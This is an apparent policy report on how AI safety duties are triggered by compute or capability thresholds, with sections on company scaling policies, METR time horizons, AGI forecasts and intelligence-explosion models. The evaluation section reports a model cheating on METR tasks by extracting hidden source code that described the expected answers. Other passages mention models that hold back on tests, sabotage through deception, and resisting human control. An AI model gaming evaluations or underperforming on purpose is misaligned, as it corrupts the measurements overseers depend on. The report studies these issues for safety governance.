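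Ansari reached a similar position in September 2026, calling thresholds a useful pre-screen that can't govern what happens after training. None of the thresholds Ansari reviewed counts inference compute. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might take only 10²⁴ if the model used much more compute on each answer. By Ord's rule of thumb, this hundredfold cut in training compute would require about 700 times as much inference compute. That would be too expensive for a service with millions of users, but someone who needs only a few answers to a dangerous question might be able to afford it. The substitution would work only on tasks where longer reasoning keeps helping.

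Maldonado would replace the fixed compute threshold with a definition based on dangerous capabilities, which the US government's AI testing centre would develop and keep up to date. This would directly address distilled models and efficient methods. But it would lose the main convenience of compute, because developers would not learn whether the law applied until they had trained and tested the model. A law could keep some of both advantages by using compute to decide who must test and the test results to decide what duties follow.

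Even then, regulators who examine only models above the threshold never learn how many dangerous ones are below it. They could test a random sample of the models below it, but a small sample is likely to miss dangerous models when they are rare. In the example, two of the 70 models below 10²⁵ are dangerous. A random sample of ten would include at least one of them only 27% of the time, and a sample of 35 would include at least one 75% of the time.

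## Should safety duties follow general capability or specific dangers?

Under a general-capability trigger, a developer takes on safety duties once its model's overall capability, or a stand-in such as training compute, passes a set level. Under a domain-specific trigger, it takes them on once the model shows a particular dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. AI companies have mostly used domain-specific triggers in their safety policies, while legislators have mostly started with general ones. General triggers are better for deciding which models to test, and domain-specific triggers are better for deciding what safeguards those models need, but specialised models need a separate rule.

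### The abilities that companies watch for

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has four thresholds.

| Threshold | What crosses it |
|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | An AI system that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
| New chemical or biological weapons | A system that can replace the world-leading specialist a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, for weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more |
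| Sabotage | A system with enough access, autonomy and skill at deception that it could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes largely from automation |

For the first threshold, Anthropic plans to filter dangerous requests, control who can bypass the filters, and secure the model against theft. The third threshold depends on how a model is used as well as what it can do. The same model might be below the threshold when used as a homework tutor but above it when given access to the code that trains its successor.

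OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar lists of dangerous capabilities. In the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of serious software flaws. In AI self-improvement, it must help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant would. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and models that might resist human control.

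A list of specific dangers can leave some out. Anthropic's four thresholds include none for hacking, although its *Policy on the AI Exponential* names cyber risk as one governments should address. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that concentrating on a few advanced abilities can distract from discrimination, damage to democratic norms and the harms of small specialised tools. They also call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, which depends on who uses a model and what safeguards it has.

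### General measures inside company policies

A company whose safety triggers are based on specific dangers still has to decide when to test for them. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required new tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute. OpenAI chose a twofold rise that year, and Google DeepMind chose a sixfold rise in 2024.

Anthropic meant its tests to leave a sixfold buffer, so that if a model passed, a similar model with up to six times the effective compute should still be below the dangerous level. The next test, at four times the effective compute, would come before the buffer ran out. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy updates page that it did not design its tests in one field to establish this buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It had relied on rough predictions instead.

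The rule also assumes that a rise in effective compute reflects similar progress in every field. Suppose new training data multiplies effective compute by ten in biology but by only two overall. The overall increase would not trigger a new test, even though the model's gain in biology would already have exceeded the buffer.

Anthropic's current policy still has a trigger based on general capability, but the trigger is no longer numerical. When Anthropic releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of the new one. It also reports on the risks of all its public models every three to six months, whether or not any has crossed a threshold.

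The threshold for automated research is partly a general measure too. It names one danger, but a company can meet it through faster progress in "aggregate capabilities". Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, effective compute grows ninefold. Two such years in one would multiply it by

$$9 \times 9 = 81$$

The standard is therefore 81-fold growth in a year rather than 18-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity might not produce that growth, because research also depends on other things, such as computing power for experiments.

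Evaluators have also used a capability index to judge the pace of AI progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's progress on the ECI had also roughly doubled since October 2025.

A doubling of the yearly gain on the ECI is hard to interpret because nobody has shown that each point represents the same amount of progress. Suppose a company's best model gains 10 points in one year and 20 in the next. If each point in the second year represents half as much progress, progress has not sped up. Measuring growth in effective compute avoids this problem, but whether progress sped up may then differ between coding and writing.

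### How a company can pass a threshold unnoticed

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated research then in force, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Because of this uncertainty, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The promise added a trigger based on general capability to the specific threshold for automated research.

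The uncertainty grew during the year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. On 6 November, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have met the policy's standard for dramatic acceleration.

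On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as saying it had relied on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, in its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the report assessed a single model and the filing covered the company's research as a whole.

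If the July models had crossed the line, Anthropic took almost four months to declare it. The length of software tasks that models can complete nearly doubles in that time, at the pace METR has measured. Outsiders also had limited means of checking. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even with full access to that evidence, METR and Anthropic's own researchers remained very uncertain about what it meant.

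Raman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds with a safety margin for such uncertainty. A lower threshold would have made a late declaration less likely, but it would also have imposed expensive safeguards on some models that did not need them.

### A general test first, then named risks

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps providers show they comply with the AI Act, combines general and specific triggers for safety duties. The Act's general test, which includes a presumption based on training compute, determines which models have systemic risk. The Code then requires providers of those models to assess four risks, which Maldonado lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for other systemic risks.

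Under this design, a strong general model must undergo a biological assessment even if nobody suspects it has biological skill. A specialised biology model may be exempt because it may not meet the test for general capability, and adding biological risk to the second list would not change that.

Three bills before the US Congress also start from a general category. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models.

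- **The FRONTIER Act.** Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original July version as aimed at the largest developers and most advanced models, with duties that vary by developer size. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft that used the 10²⁶ FLOP line. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft also covered only companies with more than $50 million in revenue. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards.
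- **The MONITOR Act.** Developers of advanced models would need approval before release. Independent organisations would do the testing.
- **The SAFE AI Act.** In this discussion draft, government evaluators inside AI companies would test frontier models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government.

The SAFE draft goes furthest in treating capability as an amount. It would let CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, limit "the rate of growth in capabilities" or the inputs to developing frontier models. Inspectors can measure compute, but a limit on capability growth would need either a scale with equal steps or a separate limit for each ability. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, according to Hashim and colleagues, although the power to order an emergency halt would apply almost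 at once.

### Anthropic's waiting period

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced measures that apply whether or not a model fails a test for a particular danger. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to improve future models' capabilities. The company calls this wait an experiment. It also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models.

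Some of the measures took staff time as well as causing delay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

Amodei, the company's chief executive, wants the law to require a version of the waiting period. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with five elements, including risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors. The speed limit would initially keep a model with "significantly greater capabilities" out of such research for perhaps 60 to 90 days. Amodei favors a waiting period because AI's role in AI research ranges from routine coding to building a successor without human help, with no obvious place to draw a line.

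With a general trigger, nobody has to find that point, but somebody still has to decide when a model is significantly more capable. GPT-6 Astra had a higher general score than Claude Fable 5.1 but a lower one in software engineering. If one company had made both models and finished Fable after Astra, Fable would have advanced the company's frontier in software engineering but not in general score. For a rule about automated AI research, the software engineering score would probably matter more.

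In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated the delays with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. The figures are medians with wide uncertainty. For the waiting periods, Lifland assumed that the rule stays in force as AI progress speeds up.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
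|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland expects the six-week postponement to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland would rather limit the compute that companies may use for AI research than block models that cross capability thresholds without matching safeguards. A compute limit would not require agreement on what a model can do. But it would slow harmless research as much as dangerous research, and it would gradually become less effective as methods improved.

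### Which arguments depend on capability being one quantity

The best argument for general triggers is that they can cover dangers nobody has listed. This argument holds if new dangers tend to appear first in the models with the highest general scores. The scores can predict this well even if no single ability produces them. The safeguards must also be general, such as protecting the model from theft, because a filter for questions about viruses would not help against an unforeseen danger.

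General triggers also impose duties on the developers of harmless models. Few such models would be above a well-chosen threshold if capability were nearly one quantity, because equally capable models would be about equally dangerous. But developers can lower some dangerous abilities separately, as O'Brien and colleagues did when they filtered material about biological threats out of a small model's training data. A purely general trigger gives a company no reason to do this, because its duties would be the same with or without filtering, whereas under a specific trigger they would be lighter.

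General capability thresholds miss narrow dangerous models only because a model can be stronger in some areas than in others. No general threshold solves this, because one low enough to include a genome model would also include a great many harmless chatbots.

Specific triggers fit the harm better, but they work only if their tests detect the danger. Anthropic found that some of its early evaluations had omitted basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering. Several tests together may offer less protection than they seem to, because the same flaw can affect them all. Suppose a model is dangerous in four fields and each field's test has a 10% chance of missing the danger. All four tests will miss it one time in 10,000 if their errors are independent, but one time in ten if the errors all come from the same poor prompting.

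A general score can help reveal such mistakes. Among the older chat models that Ren and colleagues studied, knowledge of dangerous biology closely followed general capability. If a new model has a very high general score but does badly on a biology test, its testers should check whether they prompted it well, whether it held back, and whether its developer filtered the training data. If the two abilities were unrelated, a low biology score would not suggest a problem with the test.

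Specific triggers may also come too late when dangerous abilities rise together. Suppose a company's current model scores 148 on general capability and its next one will score 159. In the first case below, each dangerous ability reaches its threshold at a fixed general score. In the second, the abilities develop separately.

| Danger | Abilities rise together | Abilities develop separately |
|---|---|---|
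| Biological weapons | Crossed at 151, so by the next model | Crossed by the next model |
| Cyberattacks | Crossed at 154, so by the next model | Crossed two models later |
| Automated research | Crossed at 158, so by the next model | Crossed four models later |

In the first case, the company needs three sets of safeguards at once. If it waits for each test result before starting on them, it will probably have none ready. It could have used the general score as a warning while planning the next model. In the second case, the general score gives little warning, but the company has time to prepare for each danger in turn. The closer capability is to a single quantity, the more a company needs a general score as an early warning alongside its specific tests.

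### The costs of testing in two stages

A two-stage rule uses a threshold of general capability to decide which models need testing, then uses tests for specific dangers to decide which safeguards each model needs. Its benefits and drawbacks depend on how many of those dangers occur in models above the threshold.

Suppose there are 100 models and four possible dangers, which makes 400 combinations. Five of these are real threats. Thirty models are above the general capability line, and they account for four of the threats. The fifth comes from a specialised biology model below the line. Testing a model for one danger costs 1 unit, and safeguards against one danger cost 10. Each test catches 90% of real threats and raises a false alarm 10% of the time. Safeguards always work.

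| Rule | Cost of tests | Cost of safeguards | Total cost | Threats missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every safeguard for all models above the line | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1 |
| Test all 100 models for every danger | 400 | 440 | 840 | 0.5 |
| Test only models above the line | 120 | 152 | 272 | 1.4 |

The two-stage rule is by far the cheapest, but it misses the most threats. It always misses the biology model, and it misses an average of 0.4 of the four threats above the line. Testing everyone costs 568 units more and misses 0.9 fewer threats on average, so a regulator who values avoiding a missed threat at well over 630 units should prefer it.

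If dangers were perfectly correlated with general capability, all five threats would be above the line. The two-stage rule would miss an average of 0.5, as few as universal testing, and use only 280 units. If dangers were unrelated to general capability, only about 1.5 of the five would be above the line on average, and the rule would miss about 3.7.

Real general-purpose models are closer to the first case, while specialised models are closer to the second. Legislators could therefore add a rule for specialised models, such as a biology test for any model trained mainly on biological data. Suppose ten models below the line in the example fit that description, including the dangerous one. Testing them for biology alone, and adding safeguards where they fail, would raise the two-stage rule's cost from 272 to 300 units and cut the threats it misses from 1.4 to 0.5. This would give the same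 protection as testing every model for everything, at little more than a third of the cost.

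## Does a single date for AGI make sense?

A forecast that AGI will arrive in a particular year needs a scale on which AI systems improve, a threshold on that scale, and a trend that shows when they will cross it. Forecasters must choose all three, and different reasonable choices can move the date by years. A date for one clearly described ability, such as doing AI research without human help, avoids much of this problem. It may also matter more than a date for AGI if that ability speeds up progress in other abilities.

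Suppose AI systems reach human level in programming in 2027, in office work in 2029 and in nursing in 2034. If AGI means human level in most of these fields, it arrives in 2029. If it means all of them, it arrives in 2034. A forecaster could also average the three dates and get 2030, a year in which none of the fields reaches human level. If all three fields reached human level in 2029, these methods would all give the same date.

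### How METR measures a time horizon

Many forecasts rest on METR's time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as a length of task. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains why length seemed a useful scale: AI agents often had the skills for each step of a job but struggled to string many steps together. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

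1. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, or an expert's estimate if METR has no reliable times.
2. The model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to task length.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

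If h is the horizon and t is the length of a task, the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

The slope β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and it averages about 0.6 on METR's original tasks. At that slope, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours would succeed at 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes.

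A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them much faster. The people METR times are new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day, and an employee who knows the project would often be quicker. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do whatever an employee does in two hours. Even within software, a model's success varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

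### The latest horizons

METR's older tasks became too short for the best models, so a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presents new evidence on models' research abilities. The new tasks include much longer ones and some that require judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

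The models did much worse at work that a computer can't check. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results good enough to use. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. There are too few such tasks to estimate a growth rate, so the 3.6-month doubling is little help in predicting when models will acquire good research judgment.

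The horizon is also hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting the attempts that involved cheating as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

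The data on how long tasks take people are another weak point. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), found that errors as large as the usual difference between people could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that scales all the horizons equally doesn't change their growth rate.

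Doublings of the time horizon may still not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the two-to-30-minute range, the relation was close to a straight line, which gives some support to extending the trend from today's longer horizons.

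Even a one-year forecast of this number can miss. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls forecasting in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, though the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66. The working week that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra is near the top of Cotra's range. The scale and threshold were fixed in advance, so the surprise came from how fast the horizon grew.

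### Different kinds of work, different dates

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same idea to nine existing benchmarks. The horizons below, for the best models in early 2025, are now far out of date, but the differences between fields are informative.

| Kind of task | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, competition mathematics, science questions | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
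| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

Video questions have no meaningful time horizon because longer videos were barely harder for the models. A question about a long film may depend on only a few moments in it.

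METR's estimates for single benchmarks are rough. Many benchmarks lacked measured human times, and some time horizons lay outside the range of tasks tested. The data also left out the main skills of management and nursing, two of the most common highly paid occupations in the United States. But the gaps between benchmarks are too large to be explained by these errors. An invented example with similar growth rates, and a task of 40 working hours as the threshold, shows how these gaps affect a predicted date for AGI.

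| Field | Horizon at the start | Doubling time | Time to reach 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 100 minutes | 4 months | 1.5 years |
| Operating a computer | 2 minutes | 4 months | 3.4 years |
| A slowly improving field | 100 minutes | 20 months | 7.6 years |

Computer use starts 50 times lower than programming but stays only about two years behind, because it grows at the same rate. The slow field falls further behind as the threshold rises. Raising the threshold from 40 hours to 160 would add eight months each for programming and computer use, but 40 months for the slow field. A slow growth rate is therefore a bigger problem for a single date than a low starting point. The four-axis study of models and people likewise gave each ability its own crossing date.

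The gap between benchmarks and ordinary work may be larger still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based time horizons with data on tasks that OpenAI and Google staff gave their own models. According to Faisal, Naam estimates that the horizon for these internal tasks, at 80% success, is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times longer. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

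Those ratios combine several differences. Naam converted ECI scores into time horizons instead of using direct measurements, and some internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Still, OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on its employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones. A forecaster who uses the benchmark trend to predict a date for AGI in ordinary workplaces would need to add a delay, and nobody yet knows how long.

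### A forecast that depends on compute

Extending a trend assumes that whatever caused it will continue. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen if growth in computing power slowed. They made the time horizon, Y, a function of effective compute alone:

$$Y = F(A \times C)$$

Whitfill and colleagues modelled AI progress using training compute and a multiplier for better methods. They assumed that methods improve through experiments, and that the number of experiments depends on the compute available for research. Slower growth in compute would therefore mean both smaller training runs and slower improvement in methods. Because time horizons and compute had both grown at steady rates since 2019, they concluded that the two rates must be proportional. If compute grew half as fast, the time horizon would take 14 months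 to double instead of seven.

One check on part of the model used families of Llama and Qwen models, in which the methods stay the same and compute varies. On average, the horizon rose in proportion to effective compute raised to the power 0.454, so a tenfold increase in compute made it about 2.8 times as long. A single slope fitted both the Llama and Qwen models fairly well, though the trend showed some sign of flattening at the top of the range.

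If compute grows more slowly after about 2028, as in OpenAI's own projections, the projected date for a one-month horizon at 50% reliability moves from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the one-month horizon comes seven years later than the simple trend implies.

Even the earlier of those dates now looks too late. A working month is about 167 hours, roughly four times a working week. At the 3.6-month doubling time Faisal reports, models would reach it in about seven months, in mid-2027. The faster doubling shows that the forecast's seven-month doubling time was a poor guide to 2026, though it doesn't test the predicted slowdown, which was not due to begin yet. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answers. Such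 training could raise the software horizon much more than other abilities, and a function of total effective compute alone can't represent that difference.

The model also leaves out research labour. Experiments are its only input, so better or more numerous AI researchers cannot speed up progress. Whitfill and colleagues say this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their successors ever faster without more hardware. Adding human staff to the model changes little, since halving the growth in compute would still cut growth in the horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%.

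### Forecasts and claims that AGI is here

Current forecasts name different thresholds as well as different dates.

| Source of the forecast or claim | What has to exist | When |
|---|---|---|
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Google | A language model that can take on an open-ended range of tasks | Years ago |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia | No stated definition | September 2026 |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | "Minimal AGI", an agent with the mental abilities people typically have | 65% chance before 2028 |
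| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher that works under human supervision | March 2028, as a goal |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years from October 2026 |

Legg's 65% estimate is provisional, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Hassabis may seem more cautious because he is forecasting something harder. The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (2026) reports that he has suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Very few people could pass that test. Legg and Hassabis could agree about what every future system will be able to do and still give different dates for AGI.

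OpenAI's target is for one ability. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI also announced that it had reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This goal is clear enough that people can agree on what it means even if they dispute whether OpenAI has reached it.

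That is harder with the claims that followed the release of GPT-6 Astra in the same month. Huang said that "AGI has arrived", and Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or test, and checks Astra against many of the tests researchers have proposed.

Astra does extremely well on some of the proposed tests. On the games of ARC-AGI-3, where the best models had scored below 1% in the spring, it scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% when the set-up preserved its reasoning between requests. It used fewer actions than the typical human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize cautions that a full score doesn't prove a system is AGI. Astra scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions, even with tools. Other proposed tests require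 abilities that nobody has tested in Astra. The Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI announced within days of the claims came from a stronger internal model, so it isn't evidence of Astra's mathematical ability.

People who have worked on AGI for decades disagree just as sharply about how to define it. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser contrasts Agüera y Arcas, who thinks the first large language models were already general though barely articulate, with Joscha Bach, who thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people from much less reading. Astra easily meets the first standard but not the second. It would probably fail a practical standard too, since even its successor fell short in Hong's trial of real office work.

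### The case for dropping the date

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025) that no such threshold will matter much when AI crosses it. Businesses would not learn how to plan, or governments what to do, from a company's announcement that it has built AGI. The effects of AI depend on how people and institutions adopt it, which takes much longer than a model release. If AGI were defined by its economic effects instead, nobody could recognise its arrival until well afterwards.

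Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan extended the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, so their objection does not depend on doubting progress. They expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects, and they see a "growing chasm" between what models can do on tasks with checkable answers and in open-ended work. METR's November results fit that description.

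This is a convincing case against planning around an announcement, but a weaker one against dates for particular abilities, because the speed of adoption varies. A hospital may need years to change how it works, while an AI company can use a new model in its own research the same day. Someone attacking a computer network doesn't need any institution's approval.

AI research is the ability that could most affect when AI systems gain the others. Mowshowitz reports that METR thinks most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic probably comes from AI doing AI research, and that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. If automated researchers can quickly improve models at law, medicine and robotics, their arrival would largely determine when models gain those abilities. But it would be clearer to call that the date of automated AI research than the date of AGI, since the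 models would still lack many human abilities at that point.

A single date could also be accurate enough if the remaining gaps closed at nearly the same time. The best example of this is ARC-AGI-3, on which models went from almost nothing to a high score in about five months. But a computer can score those games automatically, and fast progress is least surprising on tasks of that kind. Whether an error of a few years matters depends on the decision. It hardly affects someone planning a pension system, but a company that must have safeguards ready before its models can automate research needs a date for that ability and doesn't need one for nursing.

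### Intelligence explosions with one variable and with several

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated AI research compresses many years of progress into months. Such models usually reduce progress to one variable. The extended version of Whitfill and colleagues' model, which includes labour, shows how this works:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}\left(E^{1-\alpha}L^{\alpha}\right)^{\lambda}$$

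A is again the multiplier for better methods, E is the compute used for experiments and L is research labour. The exponent α sets how much labour matters compared with experiments, λ sets the return on more research, and β (unrelated to the slope of METR's curve) sets how quickly improvements become harder to find.

To get an explosion, a modeller lets AI systems do the research and assumes that L rises in proportion to A. The reasoning is that methods twice as efficient allow the same chips to run twice as many equally good AI researchers. With E held constant, the growth rate of A is then proportional to

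$$A^{\alpha\lambda-\beta}$$

Progress speeds up if αλ/β is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less. Whitfill and colleagues cite estimates for OpenAI of 0.67 for α and 0.95 for λ/β, which multiply to 0.64, so progress would slow unless the company added compute for experiments. If labour were the only input, the figure would be 0.95, close enough to 1 that a small error in the estimate could change the prediction from a slowdown to an explosion. The calculation also omits improvements in the quality of the AI researchers, which would raise the figure.

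In this model, A stands for both the efficiency of methods and the supply of researchers. A forecaster who uses the same curve to predict when AGI or superintelligence will arrive also treats A as a measure of every other ability. If research skill advances separately from those abilities, the feedback loop still works, because it needs only systems that are good at AI research, even if they can't do nursing. But forecasters would need further evidence to conclude that all other abilities will rise rapidly together. Automated researchers might have to collect data and build practice environments for each field, and some fields would still need slow trials in the physical world.

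Research skill may itself have parts that improve at different speeds. Suppose 80% of research work is coding and running experiments, and 20% is choosing questions and judging results. If AI makes the larger part s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{0.2 + 0.8/s}$$

Making coding ten times as fast would speed up research 3.6-fold, and even infinitely fast coding would speed it up only fivefold. Coding would need to be only 2.7 times as fast to double the pace of research, which is about the gain METR estimates for AI progress at Anthropic. A lab could therefore double its pace without noticing the fivefold limit that would later hold it back. The limit would disappear if judgment improved as well, so results on METR's few judgment tasks are better evidence about an intelligence explosion than another doubling of the time horizon on software tasks.

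The ECI consists largely of the kinds of task that developers already work on, so Anthropic's faster progress on it does not show that the other abilities will also improve faster. If, as AI research became automated, progress also sped up in fields that no developer is trying to improve, a forecaster would have a reason to use one variable to represent every ability.
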